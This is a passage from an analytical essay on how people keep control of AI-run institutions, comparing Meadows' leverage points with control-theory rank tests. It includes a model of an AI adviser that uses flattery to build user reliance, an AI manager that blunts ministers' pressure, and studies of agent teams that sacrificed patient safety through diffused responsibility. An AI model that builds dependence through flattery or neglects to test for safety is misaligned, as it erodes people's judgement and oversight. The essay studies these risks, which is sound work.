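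$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -x + u + k(r - x)$$

The term $-x$ returns approvals to their usual level when nobody intervenes, and $k$ is how strongly the manager corrects any departure from the target. Approvals stop changing when the right-hand side is zero, which gives

$$x = \frac{u + kr}{1 + k}$$

| Strength of the manager's response, $k$ | Effect of one unit of pressure | Effect of raising the target by one unit | Rank test for pressure |
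|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | Pass |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | Pass |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.80 | Pass |
| 9 | 0.10 | 0.90 | Pass |
| 99 | 0.01 | 0.99 | Pass |

Without the manager, one unit of pressure adds 100 approvals a week. With the manager at $k = 9$, it adds only 10, because the manager treats the increase as an error and removes most of it. Raising the manager's target by one unit adds 90. Ministers can press for approvals as freely as before, and the manager is doing what its target requires.

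The rank test does not detect this loss of influence. The office has one stock and pressure acts on it directly, so Kalman's matrix is the single number 1, whatever the value of $k$. Calculating the control effort would reveal the loss, since keeping approvals one unit higher takes ten times as much pressure at $k = 9$ as it does without the manager.

Meadows' high ranking of goals fits the model better. Changing the target has a larger effect than applying the same amount of pressure whenever $k$ is greater than 1. But if changing the target takes $c$ times as much effort as applying that pressure, it is the better choice only when $k$ is greater than $c$. For example, if changing the target requires a new law and takes ten times the effort, pressure is still slightly more effective for the same effort at $k = 9$.

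It also matters who sets the target. A strong manager increases ministers' control if they set it, because the office follows their wishes more closely, but shuts them out if the software's supplier sets it. Human managers can also defend targets stubbornly, so this problem is not unique to AI. For the model to support Kulveit and colleagues' argument, $k$ would have to rise as AI takes over, while the people affected lost access to the target. That is plausible for software that checks every decision, but it is an assumption of the model rather than a result.

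### Two agencies that run the same AI model

In a second illustration, two benefits agencies, one in the north and one in the south, receive the same instruction $u$ about how strictly to check documents. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be how far each agency's strictness is from normal:

$$\frac{dx_1}{dt} = -a_1x_1 + b_1u, \qquad \frac{dx_2}{dt} = -a_2x_2 + b_2u$$

Here $b$ is how strongly an agency responds to the instruction, and $a$ is how quickly it returns to normal afterwards. The determinant of Kalman's matrix is $b_1b_2(a_1 - a_2)$.

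Suppose many northern claimants are seasonal workers with untidy paperwork, while fraud is common in the south. Ministers want looser checks in the north and stricter ones in the south. If both agencies run the same AI model and respond identically, $a_1 = a_2$ and $b_1 = b_2$, so the determinant is zero and the rank is 1. As with the two identical tubs on one pipe, no sequence of shared instructions can make the agencies' strictness diverge.

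The pair still passes the structural test, because that test treats $a_1$ and $a_2$ as independent. With small local differences, the pair would also pass the rank test, but steering the agencies to different states could take enormous effort, as it did with the two nearly identical tubs.

The practical solution is to give each agency its own instruction, which raises the rank to 2. A single document with different rules for the north and the south would also work, because it contains two inputs. Ministers would still have to know that the regions need different treatment, and identical systems could make that harder to discover.

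Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, cite an estimate that three companies supplied 88 per cent of the enterprise market for access to large language models by late 2025. They warn that a few AI systems making the same mistakes could replace many human decision-makers making different ones. Suppose each of ten agencies has a one-in-ten chance of misreading a new rule. All ten will misread it about once in ten billion times if their errors are independent, but one time in ten if they run identical models that always read it the same way.

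The same number of agencies err on average in both cases, and with identical models a single correction would fix all ten. But until then, no agency applies the rule properly, and officials can't spot the mistake by comparing agencies' results. Chin and colleagues suggest obligations that grow with an AI company's importance to society, similar to the stricter capital rules for the world's most important banks.

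Meadows' list supports a more general warning that copying one model everywhere reduces the variety that self-organisation needs. It applies even when nobody can write the equations, but ministers wouldn't learn from it that they need separate instructions for the two agencies.

### Systems that adapt or act too quickly

The AI manager responded only to the current gap between approvals and the target. Suppose that it also learns, and keeps increasing its correction for as long as the gap lasts. Write $z$ for the correction it has learned and $q$ for how fast it learns:

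$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -x + z + u, \qquad \frac{dz}{dt} = q(r - x)$$

The learned correction stops changing only when $x = r$, so steady pressure has no lasting effect. With $q = 0.5$, after a week and a half one unit of pressure has raised approvals by about 64 a week, but the increase has almost disappeared by the sixth week. Ministers might announce success early and then not understand why the increase faded. To keep approvals 100 a week above the target, they would have to increase the pressure by half a unit every week indefinitely.

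This office also passes the rank test, because the determinant is $-q$. Ministers can briefly bring approvals and the learned correction to any pair of values, but they can't keep approvals away from the target with constant pressure of any size. Changing the target by one unit, however, eventually changes approvals by one unit.

Engineers can analyse this kind of learning because they know its form in advance, but real AI systems may adapt in ways that nobody has written down. Suppose auditors always choose large claims, and the office retrains its agents on the audited cases. The agents may become more accurate on large claims and no better on the rest. The audits would then have changed the matrix $A$, so a rank calculated before the audits may no longer apply. Meadows expects systems to resist changes at high leverage points, but her list gives no way to predict what form the resistance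 will take.

AI systems can also act faster than people can review their decisions. If agents decide 10,000 claims a day and a faulty rule makes them wrongly refuse 2 per cent, they will have wrongly refused 1,400 claims by the time of a weekly review. Suppose the errors then grow by 20 per cent a day, perhaps because the agents learn from their own decisions. A proportional response can contain them only if the daily growth rate multiplied by the delay in days is below one, and with a seven-day delay it is 1.4.

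Meadows' advice to slow a system down is useful here. The office could limit the number of decisions per day, or have software pause the agents whenever refusals rise sharply. People would choose the threshold beforehand instead of reviewing each decision, so their influence would depend more on rules and goals. But slower decisions would add to the backlog, and an office under pressure to clear it would be tempted to raise the threshold or remove the pause.

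### When AI advises the people who steer

A minister who can't keep up might turn to an AI adviser. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) shows how an adviser could gain control, even though advice seems safer than letting AI act because the minister can always ignore it. For example, someone who asks an assistant for driving directions may check them at first, then stop checking because they are usually right. A year later, the driver follows every turn and could not work out the route alone.

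Oberman represents reliance as a number $\varepsilon_t$, the fraction of a person's behaviour in round $t$ that follows the advice. It changes according to

$$\varepsilon_{t+1} = (1 - \delta)\,\varepsilon_t + \eta\,(1 - \varepsilon_t)$$

where $\eta$ is how much a message builds reliance and $\delta$ is how quickly reliance fades. The adviser earns a reward for the user's approval in each round. It can give the most helpful answer, or a slightly less useful one that builds reliance, perhaps through flattery. Users who rely on the adviser more also approve of it more, so building reliance costs approval now and earns more later.

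In Oberman's example, a message that builds reliance loses the adviser 0.1 units of approval and raises reliance from zero to 1 per cent. That increase adds 0.01 units of approval in every later round. The adviser values each round 5 per cent less than the one before, and reliance doesn't fade during a session.

In a 15-round session, a first message that builds reliance can bring rewards in the 14 later rounds. The discounted return is about 0.097, less than the adviser gives up by sending the message, so the best strategy is always to give the most helpful answer. With 16 rounds, the return is about 0.102 and building reliance becomes worthwhile. If the session never ended, the best strategy would be to build reliance for 64 rounds, until it reached 47 per cent, and then give only helpful answers. The reward for approval is enough to produce this behaviour, even if the adviser has no goal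 of gaining power.

Oberman uses the model to compare safeguards. A check at launch fails because the adviser's later messages change the reliance it measured. A cap on reliance works better, provided the conversation can't raise it, because it limits how much the person can lose from then on. Wiping the adviser's influence after every short session can remove the incentive to build reliance. The last two safeguards don't undo harm from bad advice the person has already followed, and they also restrict helpful advice.

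A cap gives only a weak general guarantee over long periods. At the example's discount rate, the upper bound on the loss is lower than the largest possible loss only if the cap is below 5 per cent. The loss in this example is much smaller, because the share of value that the person can no longer secure equals their reliance.

These results concern an ideal adviser with invented rewards, so they don't show that any existing product behaves this way. The model also leaves out people who use advice to form a different plan, such as a driver who infers traffic ahead from a detour and takes another road. It covers how far people follow advice but not changes in what they want, which Oberman leaves for future work. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to produce more of people's news, stories and companionship, and so to influence their values, but they don't measure how large that effect would be.

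Adding reliance to the model of the AI manager shows how the two kinds of lost influence combine. Let $h$ be the pressure that the minister would apply on their own judgement and $m$ the pressure that the adviser recommends, so that

$$u = (1 - \varepsilon)\,h + \varepsilon\,m$$

At $k = 9$ and with 47 per cent reliance, a unit change in the minister's own judgement moves approvals by about 0.05 units, half as much as before. If the minister relies on the adviser to the same extent when setting the target, a unit change in their own judgement about the target moves approvals by about 0.48 units instead of 0.9. Kalman's test gives the same result in every case, because it treats $u$ as a free input regardless of who chose it. If AI also compiles the figures on wrongful refusals, the minister may not see a reason to intervene.

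The highest leverage points on Meadows' list are no less exposed to this influence. If people form their views in conversation with AI, the AI may change their paradigms.

### Setting goals and achieving them

Chin and colleagues' account of control is broad enough to include both frameworks. They define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, excluding goals that would come about anyway, such as tomorrow's sunrise. To have control, a system must be able to set goals and revise them when they fail, and it needs a working control loop that senses what is happening, decides what to do and intervenes. It also needs what the cyberneticist Ross Ashby called requisite variety, meaning enough capacity to deal with the disturbances it faces. The goals of its parts must also be sufficiently aligned with those of the whole.

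| What control requires | Closest items on Meadows' list | Closest tools in control theory | What the rank test covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting and revising goals | Goals (3), paradigms (2) and transcending them (1) | A reference value or cost function | Nothing |
| A working control loop | Delays (9), balancing loops (8), information flows (6) | Measurements, feedback rules and stability limits | Whether inputs can reach every state |
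| Requisite variety | Buffers (11), balancing loops (8), self-organisation (4) | Independent inputs, limits on them and control effort | The number of independent directions, but not the effort |
| Aligned subgoals | Rules (5), goals (3) | Cost functions for separate controllers | Nothing |

The rank test therefore covers only parts of the control loop and requisite variety. Meadows' list touches on all four requirements but gives no way to check whether an institution meets them.

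Chin and colleagues also distinguish what a system could do from what it will do. A heating system may be powerful enough for a blizzard, but its settings may never let it run at full power. An office could likewise pass the rank test even if its rules prevented anyone from using its inputs.

Requisite variety can conflict with aligned subgoals. If ministers give the agents discretion instead of a strict script, the agents are better able to handle an unusual claim but also more likely to pursue the wrong goal. Neither Meadows' order nor the rank test provides a way to decide how much discretion to allow.

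Control also depends on who has it and at what level. A delivery company can control when parcels arrive without controlling how each driver steers. Similarly, a minister could hand daily decisions to AI agents and still control the benefits office, provided the minister could revise its targets and the agents followed them. People can also lose control without AI gaining any. If AI tools let people submit far more applications than the office can process, ministers may be unable to keep waiting times down even if no AI system runs the office.

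This account is more complete than either framework, but it is vague. Chin and colleagues leave the meaning of "plausibly" and "reliably" to the context, and accept that their four requirements overlap. In the Challenger shuttle disaster, for example, a rubber seal failed in cold weather. An analyst could call that a lack of requisite variety, because the seal couldn't cope with the cold, or a conflict between the goals of launching quickly and launching safely. Interventions can be just as hard to place on Meadows' list.

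Chin and colleagues suggest that organisations may need to limit AI to an advisory role on high-level goals, where it provides analysis but does not propose the goals. They reason that a bad strategic goal can be hard to recognise even long after it is set. Oberman's model suggests that an advisory role may not be enough, because an adviser with no power to act can still come to steer the person who has that power.

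Another of their suggestions, that people regularly think about their goals without AI, fits the model better. If reliance fades by 5 per cent a week without new advice, it falls from 47 per cent to 28 per cent in ten weeks. However, Oberman's model doesn't include the loss of skill, and a minister who could no longer judge policy without AI would still have to relearn how.

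## Which framework gives better guidance in AI-run systems that can be observed today?

The AI manager that defends its target and the adviser that builds reliance are models with invented numbers. Researchers have measured the effects of interventions in automated markets, social media feeds and teams of AI agents, so each framework's advice can be compared with real results. Useful advice covers where to act, in which direction and how hard. It should also be clear beforehand what result would show that the advice was wrong.

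### Automated trading

Meadows warned in 1999 that shortening the delays in financial markets would bring wild swings. In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, a US investment firm used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about 4.1 billion dollars. US regulators later reported that the program aimed to sell 9 per cent of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. The contract's price fell by more than 5 per cent in under five minutes. The exchange's software then stopped trading in it for five seconds, and the price began to recover soon afterwards. The programs of 2010 followed simpler rules than today's AI systems, but they acted too fast for anyone to supervise.

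The selling rule formed a reinforcing loop. Fast traders were passing contracts back and forth among themselves, which raised the volume, and the program responded by selling more. Let $V_0$ be the number of contracts that others would trade each minute without the program. Suppose that every contract the program sells leads to $n$ trades in total, as intermediaries pass it on. Sales in minute $t$ are then

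$$s_t = 0.09\,(V_0 + n\,s_{t-1})$$

If $n$ is 1, sales settle at about 10 per cent of $V_0$. If $n$ is 10, they settle at 90 per cent, and if it is above about 11, they grow without limit. Halving the program's 9 per cent would reduce sales at $n = 10$ from 90 per cent of $V_0$ to about 8 per cent. The values of $n$ are invented, but they show how an ordinary parameter in a trading program could be near the kind of critical range that Meadows considered rare.

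Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues examined transaction records for the day of the crash and the three days before. They found that the most active fast traders did not change their pattern of trading as prices fell. This counts against the simplest reading of Meadows' warning, that fast trading becomes unstable on its own. The same behaviour had been harmless earlier in the week, and became part of a crash when a very large seller used a program that sold regardless of price.

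Meadows' preference for longer delays in markets is compatible with the mathematics of balancing loops, which work better when delays are short, if the selling and buying loops are analysed separately. On 6 May the selling loop ran in seconds, while investors who might have thought the contract cheap needed longer to check prices and place orders. Slowing the sellers or speeding up the buyers would have helped, but slowing everyone in proportion would have produced the same crash over a longer period. The five-second pause probably helped because it stopped the selling while buyers continued to assess the price. Meadows ranks delays as a single item, so her list doesn't separate these cases.

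Trading halts can also strengthen the feedback loop they are meant to break. In January 2016 Chinese regulators began pausing trading for 15 minutes when the market fell by 5 per cent and closing it for the day at 7 per cent. Prices hit both limits on the first day of trading and again three days later, when the session lasted less than half an hour. The regulators then suspended the rule. A common explanation is that investors rushed to sell before the next limit locked them in. Both countries intervened at the same place and in the same direction, so the difference lay in the thresholds, the length of the pauses and what traders expected. Neither framework provides these without a model of how traders respond.

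Other reforms slow trading slightly all the time. The US exchange IEX uses a speed bump, which delays incoming orders by 350 microseconds so that prices can update before the fastest traders exploit old ones. In a natural experiment, Shkilko and Sokolov found that trading costs fell when rain disrupted the microwave links that give these traders their advantage between Chicago and New York. Batch auctions go further by collecting orders over a short interval and executing them all at one price, so that arriving a microsecond earlier gains nothing. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill found that races to react first made up about a fifth of trading in the largest British shares, and estimated that eliminating them would cut the market's cost of liquidity by 17 per cent.

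These results support the direction Meadows recommended, but they concern the everyday cost of trading. An auction every tenth of a second would hardly have stopped a program that went on selling for minutes. Meadows also didn't specify the size or date of the trouble she warned about, so a crash can seem to confirm her warning, but even a calm decade can't refute it. The loop equation is easier to refute, because the loop would be too weak to explain the fall if records showed that each contract sold led to only two trades. But estimating $n$ takes detailed trading records, and US regulators needed almost five months to publish their reconstruction of one afternoon.

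### Social media feeds

Feed experiments come closer to a direct test because researchers can give randomly chosen users a different ranking rule. Guess and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, gave Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed during the 2020 US election. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, switched some X users from a chronological to an algorithmic feed and did the reverse for others.

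Two later experiments changed the order of posts through a browser extension. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of moving posts up or down the feed on X if they expressed antidemocratic attitudes or hostility to the other party. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five new rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X at once. Some favoured posts likely to appeal across party lines, and one added news from a range of sources. In both experiments, participants rated how warmly they felt towards each party from 0 to 100 degrees.

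| Experiment | Users | Length | Effect on hostility between parties | Other effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Over 20,000 on each platform | Three months | None detected | Much less time on the platforms, more untrustworthy content |
| Gauthier and colleagues | 4,965 | Seven weeks | None detected | Switching the algorithm on moved policy views to the right by 0.12 standard deviations |
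| Piccardi and colleagues | 1,256 | One week, after a three-day baseline | Feelings towards the other party 2.1 degrees warmer with fewer hostile posts, 2.5 colder with more | No detectable change in engagement |
| Stray and colleagues | 9,386 | Six months | Gap between the parties 1.5 degrees smaller | Slightly less time on Facebook and Reddit, slightly more on X, and slightly worse user experiences |

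On Meadows' list, the weight a feed gives to one kind of post is a parameter, while the quantity the feed maximises is a goal. She ranks goals above parameters as leverage points, but the experiments suggest the reverse. A chronological feed abandons the goal of maximising engagement, yet neither experiment that used one found any effect on hostility between the parties. Moving one kind of post did affect it. A defender of Meadows could reply that the companies kept their goal and only exempted some users from it. No outside researcher can test what would happen if a platform gave up the goal.

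The experiment on hostile posts also gives some idea of the limits on this input. Removing 91 per cent of these posts from people's feeds warmed feelings by 2.1 degrees. If the effect is proportional, removing all of them would warm feelings by 2.3 degrees, so there is little room to increase the effect. Raising exposure by only 23 per cent cooled feelings by 2.5 degrees, but the two changes aren't strictly comparable because the added posts came from other participants' feeds and matched the user's own politics. Both measured effects are imprecise, with confidence intervals that almost reach zero.

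Six months of the new rankings produced no larger change than one week of moving hostile posts. Stray and colleagues couldn't alter feeds on phones. They also expect a bigger effect if a platform changed its ranking for everyone, because people who post for an audience would adapt to what ranks well. This is plausible but untested. The direction of the effect may also depend on the population. In a simulation in *Radicalization Kinetics under Algorithmic Exposure in a Stochastic Multiplex Model* (2026), showing people more opposing views increases polarization if many of them react by moving further away from those views, and can reduce it otherwise.

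In the experiment on X, switching the algorithm on shifted people's views on policy and current events, but switching it off did not shift them back. Gauthier and colleagues attribute this partly to the algorithm leading some users to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after returning to a chronological feed. The followed accounts are a stock in Meadows' terms and part of the state in Kalman's, so in both frameworks setting the input back to its old value doesn't return the system to where it was. The asymmetry also changes the meaning of the earlier result on Facebook and Instagram, because that study switched the algorithm off for people who had already used it and so couldn't show how it had already affected them.

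*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) describes how a major short-video platform tried to reduce late-night use. Between 1 and 5 a.m., it promoted clips of celebrities telling viewers to get some rest. Late-night use rose by 14.75 per cent during the campaign week and total use by 2.18 per cent, and use stayed higher for several weeks after the campaign ended. The explanation that best fits the data is that viewers wanted more celebrity videos than the recommendation algorithm had estimated. The algorithm learned this from their response to the clips and went on recommending related videos.

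Meadows ranks information flows sixth, and a bedtime reminder resembles her example of an electricity meter in the front hall. Her ranking suggests an explanation in hindsight, that new information can't achieve much while the system's goal is engagement, but the platform couldn't have used it to foresee the problem. A control engineer with a fixed model of the feed would have made the same mistake, because the intervention changed the algorithm as well as the viewers. The platform discovered its error because it had a randomly chosen control group and researchers tracked the users for two months.

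### Teams of AI agents

Teams of AI agents are easier to experiment on than markets or feeds, because a researcher can run the same team many times and change one thing. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model. One task was to build software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The agents had to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost below 1,000 dollars a patient. Meeting the first goal meant catching at least 27 of the 28 cases among 100 test patients, which costs at least 1,445 dollars a patient, so the agents had to choose which goal to sacrifice.

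Teams of agents sacrificed safety more often than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the sepsis detection rate of the team's software was 59 percentage points lower than that of a single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two. On a second task, recommending news without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, so neither a model's ability nor its result on one task predicted how a team would behave.

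Several remedies did not reliably help, including a group chat, reviews of one another's work, and telling every programmer to take responsibility for safety. Naming one agent as safety lead, with authority to change any file, helped more often. A safety specification written by the manager had smaller and less consistent effects on its own. Combining the two was the most reliable, although it closed only part of the gap for one model on the news task.

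The reason was largely diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished software, to notice that it harmed patients, and to fix it when they did notice. On the sepsis task, these three behaviours accounted for 84 per cent of the single agent's advantage. They correspond closely to the parts of a control loop, and naming a lead completed the loop. The specification hardly changed how often anyone tested the software. It seems to have worked by making each agent more cautious, which is closer to changing a goal. Compared with the ordinary team, naming a lead raised the share of cases caught by 26 percentage points, the specification raised it by 15, and both together raised it by 32.

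Meadows' ranking partly fits these results. She puts rules, which include who has authority, above information, and the lead did outperform the group chat. But telling every programmer to take responsibility is also a rule, and it failed. Formal tests of controllability would have been no more help in choosing between these interventions. Every programmer could already read the shared files, run the whole program and edit it, so nothing in the team's structure prevented a correction, but the team lacked an agent that treated the correction as its job.

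*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied teams of agents that work for different people and share a resource, and compared them with a single coordinating agent that served everyone. The table gives results for Claude Opus 5 as a share of the best achievable outcome, for teams whose agents could message each other.

| Shared resource | Coordinator | Team | What helped the team |
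|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget for researchers | 64% | 30% | A lead told to rank jobs by value |
| Queue for adding code to a project | 92% | 81% | Telling the agents the release manager's priorities |
| Clinic calendar | 84% | 71% | Stricter instructions about booking urgent patients |
| Group orders and bookings | About twice the team's rate | | Blocking checkout until an agent had read its messages |

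No single remedy worked everywhere. For group orders, letting only a lead check out made almost no difference. When the researchers reran failed attempts, 47 per cent succeeded with the lead and 46 per cent with no change. Blocking checkout until the agent had read its messages raised the figure to 73 per cent. This helped because someone had nearly always sent the crucial request to the agent placing the order, but in a third to a half of cases the agent checked out before seeing it. The fault was a delay, ninth on Meadows' list, and changing the rules about who was in charge didn't fix it.

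More communication could do harm. In the clinic, Opus 5 teams did 11.5 percentage points better without direct messages, because the agents could still share notes about patients. Someone who worked down Meadows' list from the top would have had no reason to expect that a lead would work for the computing budget but fail for the group orders. The researchers found the right remedy for each setting by reading what the agents had done.

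Control theory is more specific about identical agents. It predicts that they need separate inputs, as the two benefits agencies did. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes a similar problem. Nine agents chose between two services, and a group could finish all eight jobs only if at least six agents chose one service and at least two chose the other. Groups did better when each agent received a different random number than when all nine received the same one. In two of the models tested, agents chose each service about as often with different numbers as with the same number, so the improvement came from agents in the same group choosing differently from one another. Here the formal framework indicates where to act and what to change, and equal results under the two conditions would have counted against it.

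Researchers could also use agent teams to test Meadows' ranking fairly, which has never been done, by running every remedy on the same tasks with the same budget. This would take a lot of computation. One run of 74 of the scenarios in *Worse Together* with a team of Opus 5 agents processes about 3.4 billion tokens, the fragments of text that language models read and write.

### Leverage points in AI governance

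Writers on AI governance often use Meadows' vocabulary but seldom derive their recommendations from her list. In *Leverage zones in Responsible AI* (2023), Nabavi and Browne order interventions from adjusting an algorithm's parameters up to questioning the system's purpose. A company can use this ordering to see whether all its projects are adjustments to algorithms, but the ordering doesn't show that questioning the purpose would do more good, the claim in Meadows' ranking that most needs evidence.

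People had proposed the measures in *Decoding the Black Box*, such as routine audits, long before anyone called them leverage points. The paper reasonably describes audits as balancing loops that correct bias. It also presents its leverage points as a way to achieve large improvements without disruption, whereas Meadows expected systems to resist changes at the most powerful points. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) criticizes AI laws for lacking a shared account of causes, leverage points and responsibility.

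*From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (Paz, 2025) makes more use of leverage points. Paz argues that sorting AI systems into risk categories encourages firms to redesign products to fit a lower-risk category, which moves the harm elsewhere. The paper proposes that regulators instead map the actors, incentives and feedback loops around a system, look for leverage points on the map, and simulate a policy before adopting it. Meadows influences this method, but any recommendation would have to come from the map and the simulation, and its quality would depend on theirs.

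*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) uses complexity theory to argue that regulators need to be able to act early and on a large scale, before they have full information, because failures in connected systems can spread quickly. Its example is a flaw in a widely used automated trading tool. Regulators who wait for better evidence may act too late to help, as with a lockdown imposed after a virus has spread. This advice about timing can't come from a list of places to intervene. Following it also makes choosing the wrong direction more harmful, since a regulator who acts early and forcefully on poor information may repeat the mistake of the sleep reminders across a whole industry.

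### Limits on the pace of AI

Proposals from late 2026 to limit how fast AI capabilities grow closely resemble Meadows' advice to slow a reinforcing loop. Better AI helps developers build still better AI, and slower growth would give safety research, courts and regulators more time to respond. But people who feared losing control of AI had already reached the same conclusion without her. In 2023, an open letter asked laboratories to pause the training of their most powerful systems for six months. Here her framework mostly renames an existing recommendation, though it adds a reason to prefer slower growth to stronger safeguards alone.

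Control theory can help estimate how much slower growth would need to be. In the earlier model of a growing backlog, a proportional response to the excess works only if the growth rate multiplied by the delay is below one. Kolt and colleagues report that the computing power used to train AI models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and 2024. At that rate, the longest tolerable delay is between seven and nine months. If a government takes two years to notice a problem, agree on a rule and enforce it, growth would have to fall below about 65 per cent a year. With the margin of safety that Casella calculated for epidemics, the limit would be about 8 per cent.

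Lawmakers should not write these figures into law, because computing power is a poor measure of danger and the equation assumes a regulator who responds smoothly to a quantity that everyone can measure. The calculation does show that supporters of a limit would have to specify which quantity must grow more slowly, what delay they are allowing for, and the margin of safety. Paz's objection to risk categories also applies to such a limit, because developers would have a reason to seek improvements that the chosen measure misses. The advice to slow growth would prove wrong if the measured quantity grew more slowly as planned but safeguards still fell further behind.

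### What a formal analysis of AI regulation would need

Control engineers have begun to analyse recommendation algorithms in this way. De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026), in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, treat users, creators and the algorithm as three connected systems. For a user,

$$x_{t+1} = f(x_t, y_t)$$

where $x_t$ is the user's state at time $t$, such as their opinions, and $y_t$ is the content the algorithm recommends. The function $f$ describes how that content changes the user. Creators have an equation of the same kind, because they adapt to whatever the algorithm promotes.

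This formulation leads to a proposal to include fairness in the algorithm's long-run objective instead of enforcing it in every recommendation. Requiring balance at each step can reduce engagement considerably. Over a longer period, in this analysis, fairness can improve the platform's overall performance, for example by keeping new creators from giving up. The proposal follows from the framework's treatment of the feed as a system that changes over time.

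To apply formal controllability to a real platform, a regulator would need to know the function $f$. Platforms record clicks, purchases and viewing time, but these don't directly reveal a user's opinions. Field experiments can fill in parts of $f$. One experiment moved hostile posts down the feed and estimated how people's feelings responded after a week. The experiment on X showed that $x$ has to include the accounts a person follows, and the sleep reminders showed that the model also needs an equation for the algorithm's response. Each of these findings required a randomized trial with more than a thousand people, or the cooperation of a platform.

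Much less data is available on the regulation of AI more generally. *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance* (Paz, 2025) takes methods developed for studying why engineering students drop out and proposes them for AI policy. Universities have years of records on each student and can see within a few semesters whether a rule change helped. Paz acknowledges that AI governance has nothing comparable, because the rules are too new and the data too scattered.

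Even the laws that allow for correction leave out part of the feedback loop. The European Union can revise the list of uses its AI Act treats as high-risk, but Kolt and colleagues point out that it is unclear what information would lead it to do so. They consider some vagueness useful, because detailed rules can't anticipate everything. In control terms, though, the regulator has an input but no stated measurement or rule for using it. It could supply both without solving any equations, by announcing in advance which figures it will watch and what change in them would make it tighten or relax a requirement.
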